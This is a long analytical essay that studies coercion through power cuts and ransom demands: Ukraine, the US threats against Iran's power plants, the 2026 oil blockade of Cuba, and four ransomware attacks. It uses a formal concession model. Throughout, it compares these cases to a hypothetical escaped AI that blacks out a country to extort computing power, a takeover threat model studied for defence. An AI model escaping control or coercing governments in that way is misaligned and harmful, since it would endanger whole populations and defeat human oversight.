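In March 2025, after talks with the United States, Ukraine and Russia agreed to stop attacking energy facilities for 30 days, without settling the rest of the war. Each soon accused the other of breaking the agreement, and Russia later resumed large attacks on the grid. This failure gives Ukrainians reason to doubt that a larger concession would keep their heating on. In the notation of the survey section, it lowers *q*, the chance that the coercer keeps its word.

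Still, the truce was possible only because Ukraine had been attacking Russian refineries and could offer to stop in return. A country that can hurt the coercer can try to negotiate mutual restraint instead of giving in or enduring the blackout.

President Zelensky's readiness for a ceasefire in late November 2026 is weak evidence that the attacks on the grid have forced a concession. Most Ukrainians had already supported a ceasefire with safeguards before blackouts returned to Kyiv that autumn, and a ceasefire would give Russia much less than it has demanded.

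Ukraine shows that a government can refuse a coercer's main demands for years while its population suffers severe power cuts. It is much weaker evidence on whether protected leaders hold out longer than the public wants, because most Ukrainians say they want to resist too. Leaders who agree with their public would presumably act the same way with or without generators. The October polls were taken before the November cuts, and opinion could change during the winter.

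Ukraine also gets weapons, equipment and imported electricity from its allies. Griffith thought attacking a grid made sense only against a country without such help. A government facing an AI might get help from neighbouring countries too, unless the AI could reach their grids or had persuaded them to stay out.

### Iran's power plants under a deadline

The United States made the most explicit recent threat against a country's electricity. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by choking off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which in peacetime carries about a fifth of the world's oil. On 21 March, President Donald Trump said the United States would destroy Iran's power plants, beginning with the largest, if Iran did not reopen the strait within 48 hours (Dlouhy, 2026, *Trump gives Iran 48 hours on Hormuz,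 threatens power plants*).

Less than 12 hours before the deadline, Trump postponed the strikes for five days and said that the two governments had held productive talks. An unnamed source told Iran's Fars news agency that there had been no contact and that Iranian threats had made him back down. DW's *Iran's energy sites still on Trump's target list* (2026) gives both versions. Trump later extended the deadline again, then set another, which he suggested was final, for 8 p.m. Washington time on 7 April. By then he was threatening every power plant and bridge in Iran.

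Damavand, Iran's largest power plant, supplies about 43 percent of Tehran's electricity, according to DW, but its 2,868 megawatts are only about 3 percent of Iran's generating capacity. The rest of the grid could compensate for even major damage to it. DW names four other large plants of 1,600 to 2,400 megawatts each. Destroying all five would remove roughly 9 to 13 percent of national capacity. To black out the whole country, the United States would also have had to hit many smaller plants, substations, transformers and transmission lines.

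An attacker could also reduce the fuel supply. Gas-fired plants produce about 85 percent of Iran's electricity, and Israel struck the South Pars gas field a few days before Trump's first ultimatum. Griffith describes cutting off fuel as a slow way to stop a power station, at least one that burns coal or oil and has plenty in storage.

On the morning of the April deadline, an Iranian official, Alireza Rahimi, urged young people, athletes, artists and students to form human chains around power plants. Mroue, Gambrell and colleagues reported in *Trump warns a 'whole civilization will die tonight'* (2026) that Iranian media had published some pictures of people doing so. It was unclear how many people took part, or whether these were brief displays that the government had encouraged. President Masoud Pezeshkian said that 14 million people had volunteered to fight and that he would join them.

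These claims can't show what Iranians wanted, because a government that controls the media can easily make obedience look like enthusiasm. A teacher in Tehran, who asked the Associated Press not to name her, said that many opponents of the Islamic system had hoped the American attacks would quickly bring it down. She had come to fear chaos and life without electricity, water, gas or the internet. One interview proves little, but it suggests that someone can oppose both the government and the people attacking it.

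### Leaders who were targets themselves

Iran's leaders might have suffered less than most people in a blackout while facing a much greater risk of assassination. Generators would not have protected them from missiles, as Khamenei's death had already shown. As the April deadline approached, intense airstrikes were hitting Tehran, including residential neighbourhoods, and Mroue and colleagues note that earlier strikes of this kind had targeted government and security officials.

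Such danger should make leaders concede sooner only if conceding would end it. In the first invented case from the opening section, the president expected to lose 5 by holding out, compared with 20 for *P* × *c*, so he refused. Suppose the coercer also threatens his life, adding an expected loss of 30. If the danger stops as soon as he concedes, his expected loss from holding out rises to 35, and he gives in. If the coercer will keep trying to kill him whatever he does, the 30 is added to both choices and he still refuses. He has even more reason to refuse if conceding would make him easier to kill.

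Iran's leaders had good reason to fear one of the last two possibilities. Their attackers had killed the supreme leader on the first day of the war, well before Trump issued the ultimatum about the strait. Reopening the strait would have given up Iran's best means of hurting the United States without protecting any official from the next strike.

Milošević faced a milder version of this danger. NATO missiles hit his official residence in April 1999, and aircraft repeatedly struck one of his villas and the command bunker there. Hosmer doubts that fear of death greatly influenced his decision, because he could move between safe houses in civilian areas. He could also reasonably expect the bombing to stop if he accepted the terms, as it did.

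Killing a leader may also make a concession harder to arrange. During the Hormuz crisis, Iran's president, the speaker of parliament, the Revolutionary Guard and the Defence Council all made public statements or threats. Outsiders could not easily tell which of them had the authority to reopen the strait, or whether the others would obey. The Guard had the weapons to keep ships out and could have refused to reopen it. An AI that killed or frightened off a cabinet's members might likewise leave nobody able to deliver the computing power it wanted.

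### Threats in return

Iran responded to the threat to its grid by threatening essential services in other countries. Before the first deadline, the Revolutionary Guard said it would attack energy infrastructure, information technology systems and desalination plants across the region. Several Gulf cities depend on desalinated water. The Guard also said the strait would stay shut until Iran had rebuilt any power plants the United States destroyed, so carrying out the threat would have delayed the reopening Trump wanted. The Defence Council threatened to lay mines in the strait and across the Persian Gulf.

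The people who would have suffered most from this exchange had no say in it. They included Iranians who needed electricity and residents of Gulf cities who needed water. Trump was not fully protected either, because the closure had raised fuel prices before the American midterm elections in November. By 7 April, Brent crude, the international oil benchmark, cost around 50 percent more than at the start of the war. Voters' petrol bills gave him a reason to want a deal quickly, much as angry tenants would give the president one in the opening scenario.

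On the day of the deadline, Mroue and colleagues listed strikes on railway and road bridges, a train station and a petrochemical site, but none on a power plant. The day before, Iran had rejected a proposed 45-day ceasefire and said it wanted a permanent end to the war. Mediators from Pakistan, Egypt and Turkey were still carrying messages. An official involved in the talks said Iran had linked reopening the strait to sanctions relief, and that the United States was open to easing some sanctions. Seventeen days of threats against the grid had led to bargaining but not to a full reopening of the strait. In July, Trump renewed his threat against the power plants.

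This first stage of the crisis is evidence about a threatened blackout, not about how long Iran's leaders would have endured a real one. The repeated extensions may have made the threat less believable, but they may also have kept it useful, because a government can still save an intact power plant by conceding.

Serbia, which conceded, had much less to bargain with than Ukraine or Iran. Milošević had expected to gain leverage by driving hundreds of thousands of Albanians out of Kosovo, but this only hardened NATO's position. He could not shoot down many aircraft, and he lost Russia's support. Ukraine could hit Russian refineries, and Iran could close the Strait of Hormuz. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and the demands were very different, but a country's ability to hit back may affect whether it concedes as much as its leaders' access to backup power does.

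An escaped AI has no refineries or voters. A government could threaten to switch off data centres where it might be running, but in the opening scenario nobody has found all its computers. Switching off every large data centre in the country would also hurt the hospitals, banks and companies that use them, adding to the damage the government was trying to stop.

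## Cuba's blackouts under the 2026 oil blockade

Cuba is much less able to retaliate than Ukraine or Iran, yet by early December 2026 its government had held out through ten months of an American oil blockade. This is the closest current case to the opening scenario because an outsider has helped keep a whole country short of electricity, set conditions for relief, and approached individual members of a small ruling group.

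President Miguel Díaz-Canel heads the government, but *Rep. Díaz-Balart*, a March Miami Herald article by Gámez Torres, describes Raúl Castro, then 94 and formally retired, as Cuba's ultimate authority. The armed forces have seats on every important decision-making body and control much of the economy through the conglomerate GAESA.

### Ten months without enough fuel

Cuba relies heavily on oil for electricity and produces barely 40 percent of the fuel it needs, according to OPB's *Cuba's power grid collapses and plunges eastern provinces into a major blackout* (2026). Venezuela supplied much of the rest until American forces captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. PBS reported that Trump then said Cuba would get no more Venezuelan oil or money and urged Cuba's leaders to make a deal, without explaining what kind. On 29 January he signed an executive order threatening tariffs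 on any country that supplied Cuba with oil. This put pressure on Mexico, which Cuba had come to depend on (Fortune, 2026), and Mexico stopped its shipments.

On 13 March, Díaz-Canel said that no petroleum had arrived for three months and that two power plants had shut down for lack of fuel oil and diesel (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). The national grid collapsed three days later. The United States let one Russian tanker through at the end of the month, but its cargo had run out by mid-May. On 13 May the energy minister, Vicente de la O Levy, said Cuba had no fuel oil, no diesel and no reserves, and that many districts of Havana were without electricity for 20 to 22 hours a day.

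The whole grid failed three times in the first half of July and again at the start of August. América TeVé's *Díaz-Canel promete desarrollo, empleo y “justicia social* (2026) reports nine such failures that year by 2 December. Counts differ, perhaps because some include large regional failures. The Council on Foreign Relations counted three nationwide blackouts in March alone, while South China Morning Post's *More hardship in fuel-starved Cuba, hit by third nationwide blackout this year* (2026) called the one on 6 July the third of the year.

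The state utility's daily forecasts are a better guide to ordinary days. The figures below come from Aguilar's *Cuba Faces Historic Power Outages as Electrical Deficit Exceeds 2,200 MW* (2026), The Rio Times' *Cuba Outages Persist as Plant Unit Due Back* (2026) and América TeVé.

| Forecast for | Capacity available (megawatts) | Peak demand (megawatts) | Share of demand met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | 1,065 | 3,200 | 33% |
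| 9 November | 1,085 | 2,850 | 38% |
| 1 December | 1,058 | 2,780 | 38% |
| 2 December | 1,135 | 2,800 | 41% |

The shortfall shrank after June mainly because people needed less electricity, possibly because of cooler weather. Cuba had only slightly more generating capacity in December than in June, and on 30 November the utility cut power during all 24 hours of the day.

### How much of this is the blockade?

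The grid was failing before 2026. Rodriguez (2026), in *Trump's blockade of Cuba has created an upside-down world*, writes that blackouts began to worsen five years earlier because of a crumbling grid, older American sanctions and failed economic reforms. William LeoGrande, a Cuba specialist at American University, says in KIOS's *Cuba hit by island-wide blackout as energy crisis deepens* (2026) that the infrastructure was far past its normal useful life. On 1 December, three thermal power units had broken down and four more were under maintenance.

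The blockade still made a large difference. The Russian cargo brought some relief in April, and outages rose sharply once the fuel was gone, which is rough evidence of the blockade's effect. Rodriguez reports that most cuts used to be scheduled and last two or three hours, but by August they could last 30 hours or longer and nobody knew when they would end. Ed Augustin, a journalist in Havana interviewed for The World's *Cuba’s power grid buckles as people face extended blackouts* (2026), recalls that most Cubans already lacked power for most of the day in 2025. The size of the change therefore depends on whose account of that year is right.

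In September, more than 1,200 megawatts of capacity was idle for lack of fuel, according to *Cuban Government Boasts About Electrical Improvements Despite Over 1,200 MW Remaining Idle* (Dominguez, 2026). If the same was true on 1 December, fuel for all of those plants would have covered roughly two-thirds of the 1,752 megawatts the utility expected to cut that evening. But some of the plants might not have started even with fuel, and the government was short of cash for fuel even before the blockade.

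A coercer can't sell relief from the part of a blackout that it doesn't control. Let *f* be the share of the blackout cost that would disappear if the coercer kept its word. Conceding is then better when

*f* × *q* × *b* > *P* × *c*.

In the first invented case, the tenant's *b* was 30 and *P* × *c* was 10. If *f* is two-thirds and the coercer has an even chance of keeping its word (*q* = 0.5), the two sides are equal, so the tenant has no reason to prefer either choice. Years of neglect have probably made the blockade more painful for Cubans, but they have also left the United States with less to offer.

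### Who still has power

Hospitals are among the first to get power back. On the night of the March collapse, crews had reconnected several hospitals and about 42,000 customers in Havana, some 5 percent of the city, and officials said communications would be next. Oppmann and Rios (2026) report in *Trump muses over ‘taking Cuba’ as island’s power grid collapses* that by the following afternoon all of the capital's health centres had power, compared with about 55 percent of its customers. Augustin says that hospital generators usually work and have diesel. But Rodríguez Mega and Kanno-Youngs report that life-support machines can lose power for several minutes before the generators start, and some hospitals have cancelled operations.

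Ordinary homes get far less. On 12 August, the news agency EFE expected Cubans to have two or three hours of electricity on average, with 69 percent of the country cut off at the worst moment (ABC Color's *Cuba tendrá apagones este miércoles* (2026)). If the cuts were shared equally, each home would get more than seven hours a day, because at least 31 percent of the country would have power at any time. So if both figures are right, some circuits must stay on nearly all the time. They would make up about a fifth to a quarter of the country, assuming the average describes homes subject to rotating cuts. This is only an inference, and EFE's average may be imprecise.

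It is hard to find out who besides hospitals is on those circuits. An Airbnb host in the beach resort of Varadero told Oppmann and Rios that the town often escaped blackouts, which suggests that tourist areas have had some protection. The national collapse in March still reached Varadero. Figures for ministries, barracks and leaders' homes are even harder to find. Senior officials very likely have backup power, but Cuba provides no measurement of their advantage. Havana may also do better than the provinces, where cuts can last for days. In September the government claimed that generation shortfalls were causing no blackouts in Havana, but Dominguez says the city's own data contradicted this.

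People with enough money can also protect themselves by buying a gas generator. Augustin puts the price at about $1,000, which is more than four years' pay at the average salary of under $20 a month. Families with relatives in Miami can sometimes get the money from them, but Black Cubans are less likely to have such relatives. Nearly three million people have no running water at home, up from about one million a year earlier, partly because 80 percent of the country's water depends on electric pumps.

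### The protests in Havana

On the evening of 13 May, crowds of hundreds in several outlying neighbourhoods of Havana blocked roads with burning rubbish, banged pots and shouted "Turn on the lights!" It was the city's largest night of protest since the crisis began in January, according to Arab News' *Protests flare across Havana as power cuts deepen amid US blockade* (2026).

A government can answer that demand locally without finding more fuel. Suppose ten districts each get three hours of electricity a day, and two of them protest. The government could take an hour and a half from each of the other eight and raise the protesting districts to nine hours each. That might end the protest and so lower the leaders' risk of losing office (*h*), while total hardship stayed the same and Washington gained no concession. The risk for the government is that the other districts would learn that protesting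 brings more electricity.

Even if the protesting districts got their electricity back that night, the city as a whole did not. The next day, OPB reported outages of 24 consecutive hours in Havana. Rodriguez describes further protests in several municipalities by August, after blackouts of more than 48 hours, so the authorities had not found a lasting way to stop the protests. National totals in megawatts can't show whether protests changed which districts got electricity. That would require comparing hours of supply in districts with and without protests, before and after the protests took place.

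In June, weeks after the protests, the government made private fuel imports easier and announced more economic concessions. The protests may have added to the pressure on the government, but nothing links the June measures specifically to them. The United States had also tightened sanctions at the start of May, and CIA Director John Ratcliffe visited Havana the day after the protests.

### Penalties and promises for insiders

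The United States has also put pressure on parts of the ruling group. On 7 May it imposed sanctions on GAESA, the military's business conglomerate, which controls up to 40 percent of the economy, according to an estimate cited by the law firm Steptoe. The sanctions also threaten foreign companies that deal with GAESA. Augustin says that two European shipping companies, which had carried an estimated 60 percent of Cuba's imported food, stopped serving the country as a result. In Davis's model the government shifts the loss onto the public, but here sanctions aimed at the generals' businesses affected ordinary Cubans' food supply without the government having to do that.

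Washington has sent mixed signals about what would happen to leaders who gave in. In March, Latin America Reports' *U.S. reportedly closing in on economic deal with Cuba* (2026) relayed a USA Today story about a planned deal that would let Raúl Castro and Díaz-Canel leave politics and stay on the island. The American indictment of Castro makes such a promise harder to believe. Maduro is in jail in New York, and Ratcliffe urged the officials he met in Havana to learn from the operation that toppled Maduro, according to Axios' *CIA director visits Cuba for rare meeting* (2026).

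*Secret U.S.-Cuba Energy Deal Could Have Solved Crisis, But Was Thwarted* (Castillo, 2026) summarises a Miami Herald investigation that relied on a direct source. The United States reportedly offered to supply oil if Cuba removed President Díaz-Canel and either privatised the state oil company, CUPET, or opened it to foreign investors. The offer went through Raúl Castro's grandson, Colonel Raúl Guillermo Rodríguez Castro, who met advisers close to Secretary of State Marco Rubio in Saint Kitts and Nevis. He reportedly answered that the family was open to economic reform but would not give up power or remove the president on Washington's orders.

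*U.S.-Cuba Talks Stall Over Diaz-Canel's Ouster Condition, Reports The Atlantic* (Vasquez, 2026) gives a similar account, drawn from an October article by Kevin Sieff in The Atlantic. In this account, the demand for Díaz-Canel's departure halted the talks. Both summaries appeared on CubaHeadlines, a site openly critical of the Cuban government. An American official and another source had confirmed in March that Washington wanted him out, so that part has independent support.

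In theory, this was an attractive way to split a coalition, because Díaz-Canel would have lost his office while the family might have kept much of its influence, much as Maduro's colleagues did in Venezuela. The family may have refused on principle. It may also have seen that dropping one ally at an outsider's request would make every other ally feel less secure, the danger Zeilberger identified in purges.

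In its talks with the colonel, the United States was also poorly placed to promise his relatives, the Castros, much. Trump could withdraw his executive order, but a 1996 law sets conditions for lifting the wider embargo. Chatham House's *How far will Trump push Cuba?* (2026) lists the removal of all Castros from government among those conditions. Cuban-American members of Congress objected loudly to any deal that left the family in place.

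### Fuel for private firms

The Miami Herald's *Trump allows U.S. companies to resell Venezuelan oil to Cuba's private sector*, published on 25 February, reports that American companies could export fuel to private firms and individuals in Cuba, but not to the government, the army or certain hotels run by the military. A person familiar with the plan said the aim was to make Cuba depend on the United States for energy.

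By October the policy had made daily life easier for some people. Hindustan Times reported that petrol had fallen to about $2.50 a litre, half its earlier price, and that public transport had picked up. People with generators could keep them running more easily. But private firms have no refineries or power stations, so the new supply was light fuels such as petrol and diesel. It did not fix the grid, and families who depended on the grid still had blackouts.

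This may have weakened the pressure on the government. Cheaper diesel gives people with generators and businesses less reason to protest, and they are often better able to organise than people queuing for water. Some fuel may also be reaching the state, whose tankers fill up at the private stations. Many Cubans say the new fuel traders are the children of senior officials.

If so, the United States is rewarding members of the elite without asking for anything in return. Payments in Dal Bó's scheme are conditional, but a minister's son who sells diesel makes money whether or not his father supports a deal. This gives him a reason to want good relations with Washington, but he has an equally good reason to protect the government that gave him the licence.

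Washington has not followed the policy consistently either. A Florida company, Vanguard Energy, planned to send tankers carrying up to 250,000 barrels for private customers and store the fuel in CUPET's tanks. In June the United States refused it a licence and put CUPET under sanctions, as LatinNews' *CUBA* (2026) reported. On 30 September the United States moved to freeze American bank accounts used by Cuban entrepreneurs. American fuel exports to Cuba had already fallen by 39 percent that month, to 343,000 barrels, for unclear reasons. An entrepreneur deciding whether to side with the United States would have to wonder whether it would still be selling fuel by the spring.

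### What the government conceded

The government has made concessions where its leaders had the least to lose. The table compares the main American requests with what Cuba had done by early December. The middle column is a judgement, since nobody outside the ruling group knows how its members rank these losses.

| Request | Likely cost to the leadership | Response |
|---|---|---|
| More room for private business | Low, and some relatives may profit | 176 economic measures, an end to the state's fuel monopoly and a law inviting private firms into the oil industry |
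| American aid delivered through the Catholic Church | Low | Accepted, with deliveries since July |
| Release of political prisoners | Moderate | 51 prisoners freed in March, though Cuba did not say whether any were political |
| Privatisation of the energy sector in return for fuel and aid | Moderate to high | Formally rejected |
| Díaz-Canel's removal | High | Refused |
| Free elections | Very high | No concession |

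The break-even model predicts this pattern for a sheltered coalition. Hindustan Times judges that the government passed the 176 measures largely to appease the Americans. But Cuba began opening to private business before the blockade, legalising freelance work in 1993 and small companies in 2021, so it might have taken some of these steps anyway.

Prisoner releases may be the next test of Cuba's position. On 18 November, two Democratic members of Congress wrote to Díaz-Canel asking him to free more than 200 prisoners whose cases the two governments had discussed. Rights advocates put the total at more than 1,300, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Ask Cuba to Free 200+ Prisoners* (2026). Responsible Statecraft reported that Cuba had earlier said it would negotiate over prisoners, market reforms and compensation for confiscated property in exchange for investment and partial sanctions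 relief. Its refusal therefore seems to be more about who governs than about whether to bargain.

### What the Cuban public wants

Cuba's leaders may well be holding out longer than the public would, but this is hard to confirm. Free polling is scarce, and protests over electricity don't show which American terms people would accept. Of about five people Augustin spoke to in Havana one morning in July, three blamed only the government for the blackouts and two also blamed sanctions. That sample is too small to represent ten million people, although Augustin says that most Cubans he meets blame the government. Nearly two million people have left the country since 2020, probably including many who wanted change.

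The demands also differ from an AI's. A Cuban who wants free elections may gain a great deal if the government concedes them. For that person the concession cost *c* is negative, and conceding would make sense even without a blackout. Handing computing power to a hostile AI, by contrast, would harm almost everyone. The gap between leaders and public may therefore be wider in Cuba than in a country coerced by an AI, even if Cuba's leaders have no better generators.

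### Looking for a split

The colonel's meetings are weak evidence that Cuba's leadership is divided. *Díaz-Canel Defends El Cangrejo's Negotiations with Marco Rubio's Team* (Smith, 2026) recounts that in July Díaz-Canel publicly defended the talks and said "us" was the right word for those conducting them. A leadership that has chosen its own envoy can look divided to outsiders, particularly to American politicians who hope it is. But Díaz-Canel might also have been feigning support for talks he could not stop.

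The evidence would be stronger if a senior officer publicly backed terms that the president had rejected, a unit refused to break up a protest, or GAESA's managers accepted a deal that the party disowned. A wave of dismissals in the army would be harder to interpret because, as in Wong and colleagues' model, it could mean that the leaders feared betrayal, whether or not anyone had planned it.

In October, Cuba's envoy in Washington said that the two sides had only channels of communication. On 4 December, Trump said that Cuba's leaders were calling all the time and wanted a deal, but by the next day 14ymedio's *Las negociaciones con el régimen están estancadas* described the talks as stalled. If the government gives in, it will be hard to attribute that to the blackouts alone, because its leaders may also fear military action. Trump told a rally in October that the United States would "take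 care of Cuba on our way back from Iran", and Cuba's leaders have already seen what American forces did in Venezuela.

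## Ransomware: when the payer and the sufferers are different people

Unlike the United States in its dispute with Cuba, ransomware gangs have no army, so fear of invasion can't explain why a victim gives in. They break into a victim's computers, lock the files with encryption, and demand money for the key. Many also steal data and threaten to publish it. Like the escaped AI in the opening scenario, a gang controls systems but no territory, hides where the police can't easily reach it, and needs somebody else to agree to its demand.

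In each of the four attacks below, many people suffered who had no part in the decision.

| Attack | Demand or payment | Who decided | Who suffered | Disruption | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline, United States, May 2021 | About $4.4 million | The company's chief executive | Drivers in the south-east | Pipeline shut for five days | Paid within about a day |
| Ireland's health service, May 2021 | About $20 million | The government | Patients | About four months until nearly all systems worked | Refused |
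| Costa Rica, April to June 2022 | $10 million, then $20 million; $5 million in a second attack | Two successive presidents' governments | Taxpayers, traders, teachers and patients | About two months | Refused |
| Change Healthcare, United States, February 2024 | About $22 million | The chief executive of its parent company | Patients, pharmacies and doctors | Weeks for most services, months for some | Paid |

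### What payment could buy

Colonial's pipeline carries nearly half of the fuel used on the American East Coast. When a gang called DarkSide locked some of Colonial's computers, the company shut the pipeline to stop the malware from spreading. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, paid the ransom the next day, before the worst queues at petrol stations, in response to the harm he expected rather than to angry drivers. The gang's decryption tool was so slow that Colonial relied largely on its own backups, and the pipeline stayed shut for four more days.

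Change Healthcare passes claims and prescriptions between American pharmacies, doctors and insurers. Its parent company, UnitedHealth, paid a gang called ALPHV, partly to protect patients' data. ALPHV's leaders kept the money, cheating the associate who had carried out the attack, and a second gang soon used the data to demand another ransom. UnitedHealth's coercer didn't keep its word (a low *q*, in the notation used for Cuba). Colonial had a different problem, because the key it received ended little of the harm (a low *f*).

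Six days after the attack on Ireland's health service, a gang called Conti handed over the decryption key for free, though it still threatened to publish patients' records. Even with the key, the health service needed until September to restore nearly all its systems, so paying on the first day would probably not have spared patients months of disruption.

### Conti's appeal to Costa Ricans

On 17 April 2022, Conti disabled the tax and customs systems of Costa Rica's Finance Ministry, then attacked other agencies, according to *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, a case summary from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia. President Carlos Alvarado had three weeks left in office. *Conti ransomware claims responsibility for the attack on Costa Rica* (Paganini, 2022) quoted him as saying that the state would pay the criminals nothing.

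His successor, Rodrigo Chaves, took over on 8 May and declared a national emergency. The handover was poor. An official named Mora told Americas Quarterly that his team had met the incoming team only once, on the Friday before the inauguration.

Six days into Costa Rica's new presidency, Conti tried to turn the public against the government. The Record's *Ransomware gang threatens to ‘overthrow’ new Costa Rica government* (2022) reproduces the messages. The gang doubled its demand to $20 million, said it would delete the decryption keys in a week, and implied it would start calling officials. It asked every resident to organise rallies in favour of paying, and suggested people might want to change the government if it couldn't stabilise the situation. It also said it was determined to overthrow the government by cyberattack.

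Conti was openly trying to turn the public's suffering into a risk to the president's office (*h*). There is little sign that it worked. CCDCOE's account, which continues well past the end of the crisis, mentions no rallies for payment. The unions it mentions negotiated with the government to get workers paid while the computers were down. By 21 May the government had agreed to advance the pay of 3,160 teachers, a grievance it could settle without giving Conti anything.

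Chaves also does not seem to have become unpopular quickly. CIOdD's *Encuesta Nacional percepcion del Gobierno RCR a 100 dias de la Administracion* (2022), from a research centre at the University of Costa Rica, noted that observers were speaking of a "honeymoon" as he approached his hundredth day in office. New presidents are often popular, so this is weak evidence about how the attack affected his popularity.

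Conti had also weakened its own position by publishing 97 percent of the 670 gigabytes it had stolen, so paying could no longer keep much of the data secret. Hosmer feared a similar mistake in Serbia. Conti's threat to overthrow the government can't have helped either, because Baliga's model implies that people resist more when they doubt that a coercer's aims are limited. Brett Callow, a ransomware analyst quoted in SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Gang Threatens to Overthrow Costa Rica Government*, dismissed that threat as noise and thought the gang only wanted money, but he took the danger of further disruption more seriously.

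Chaves could also blame others. SecurityWeek reports that he accused Alvarado of not investing in security and of responding too weakly, and claimed that the attackers had collaborators inside the country. Prorok's argument implies that a leader who isn't to blame can concede more easily, but in Costa Rica the lack of blame may have made it safer to hold out. Nobody has tested these explanations against one another. Conti was also breaking up by then, so its campaign was short.

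### What refusal cost

Costa Ricans had to calculate their taxes by hand and pay them at a bank. Imports and exports backed up, and a chamber of commerce estimated the losses at $125 million in the first 48 hours. On 31 May, a second gang, Hive, attacked the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals. The fund shut down its critical systems, including patients' digital records, and hospitals cancelled some 30,000 medical procedures, according to Americas Quarterly.

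*Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets*, a 2024 World Bank book, estimates that the crisis cost 2.4 percent of a year's GDP, or roughly $1.6 billion. That is about 80 times Conti's final demand, but the comparison overstates the harm of refusing to pay. Some shipments were delayed rather than lost, much of the damage came before the government could have recovered with a decryption key, and paying Conti would not have stopped Hive.

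Still, refusal is hard to explain if the government stood to lose only the ransom by paying. Suppose that in mid-May it expected another $400 million of damage, that the keys would prevent half of it, and that Conti had an even chance of keeping its word. Paying $20 million would then have prevented $100 million of damage on average. Even a government certain that it could eventually rebuild its systems (*P* = 1) should refuse only if it would lose more than $100 million by conceding, so losses other than the ransom must be worth at least $80 million to it. These could be the harm from future attacks, which the public would share, or the humiliation of a new president, which the public mostly would not.

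### Why the companies paid

None of the four decision-makers suffered as most victims did. Blount could presumably still get petrol, and few Irish ministers are likely to have had a scan cancelled. Since this was true of all four, it can't explain why two paid and two refused.

The companies stood to lose more money from the disruption than a state would. Colonial earned nothing while its pipeline was closed, and UnitedHealth risked losing business. The $22 million ransom was about half an hour's revenue for UnitedHealth. A state can borrow, and its citizens can't switch to another tax authority, although Costa Rica did lose the use of its tax systems for weeks.

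Companies also have reason to pay quickly because customers may sue them if services fail or private data leaks. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Dear Mary* (2024) explains that private businesses can generally pay a ransom under American law. However, the US Treasury can penalise anyone who pays a group under sanctions, even unknowingly.

Future attacks matter more to a state than to a company because the state is responsible for all the potential victims. Suppose a company's $20 million payment encourages ten further attacks, each costing its victim $10 million, and one of them hits the same company. The company's concession cost is $30 million, but the state's is $120 million. If paying would prevent $60 million of disruption, the company should pay and the state should refuse. A sheltered decision-maker can therefore give in too soon, because the company bears much of the disruption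 but little of the harm its payment causes others.

Ireland's refusal to pay did not stop Conti from attacking another government a year later. One state's refusal may do little to deter gangs unless they expect other states to refuse too.

### Laws that take away the choice

Some governments have decided that local officials and managers should not be free to pay ransoms. On 3 December 2026 the UK announced a ban on payments by hospitals, schools, councils and operators of critical infrastructure, including power stations. Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* says the measure will go into the National Security Bill, so it is not yet law. Central government already had a policy of not paying. Earlier in the year, Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience might* said the plan had apparently lost momentum.

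Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* reports that the government has given no timetable for the ban and has not explained how it would enforce it. Fines are possible. Companies outside the ban could still pay, but medium and large ones would have to report an attack within 72 hours, according to Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils*.

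Several American states already have such laws:

- North Carolina forbids state and local bodies to pay or even communicate with the attackers, under North Carolina General Assembly's *State entities and ransomware payments* (2021).
- Florida forbids state agencies, counties and municipalities to "pay or otherwise comply with a ransom demand", in the words of Florida Senate's *Ransomware incident compliance* (2023).
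- Tennessee has forbidden state entities to pay since March 2024, as LegiScan's *TN HB1733* (2024) records.
- Ohio lets a local government pay only if its legislative body formally approves and states why payment is in the community's interest, under Ohio Revised Code's *Section 9.64* (2025).

A ban works like Schelling's stubborn agent, since a hospital manager who can't legally pay is a poor target for threats. NewsChannel 5's *We will not pay hackers* reported that William Lamberth, who sponsored Tennessee's law, hoped a public refusal would make the state less of a target. North Carolina's rule against communicating with attackers goes further because it also blocks the private offers that Dal Bó's scheme requires, at least for officials who obey it. Ohio relies on publicity instead. *Ohio law to require local governments to formally approve ransomware payments* (2025) says local governments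 must approve payments at a public meeting, so residents can punish members for their votes. As on Dal Bó's council, this discourages payment only if residents oppose it.

It is uncertain whether bans reduce attacks. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) reports that some of the 38 participants at a 2025 workshop held by RUSI, a London defence think tank, doubted that a British ban would make much difference. They argued that most attackers are opportunists and that British victims are probably less than a tenth of the world total. Support was stronger in the government's consultation, where 72 percent of respondents backed the ban and 60 percent expected it to deter attacks, according to Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy*. The consultation was not a poll of the public, because respondents chose whether to take part.

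If a ban on ransom payments fails to deter an attack, it widens the gap between the people who suffer and the people who decide. Patients bear the disruption, and the hospital manager who sees it can no longer end it by paying. Legislators, who may be far away, decided against payment before they knew how bad the attack would be. They could grant an exemption when people started dying, but a gang that expected this would be deterred less.

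### Four cases and a payment rate

Victims paid in two of the four attacks, but four cases are too few to show how often victims pay in general. Even if the four were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent. They are also not random, because they are famous for the damage they did. Help Net Security cites figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, showing that fewer than 30 percent of victims paid in 2025, the lowest rate on record.

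That rate could also be too low, because victims who pay have good reason to keep it secret. The World Bank book estimates that more than 40 percent of cyber incidents go unreported. Suppose 60 of 100 attacks become known and 30 percent of those victims pay, while 80 percent of the 40 hidden victims pay. The real rate would then be 50 percent.

The contrast between companies that pay and states that refuse is just as weak. Conti was behind the Irish attack and the main Costa Rican one, while the FBI has linked ALPHV's developers to DarkSide, so the difference could be partly due to the gangs involved. There are also many exceptions. Two small Florida cities, Riviera Beach and Lake City, paid about $1 million between them in 2019, before the state banned such payments. The aluminium company Norsk Hydro refused to pay that year.

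### When the demand is for lasting power

Ransomware victims can sometimes get their money back. American investigators recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins that Colonial had paid. A government that gave an escaped AI computing power might never recover it, because the AI could use the machines to copy itself elsewhere. Jackson and Morelli's warning about payments that strengthen an aggressor applies more to an AI than to a ransomware gang.

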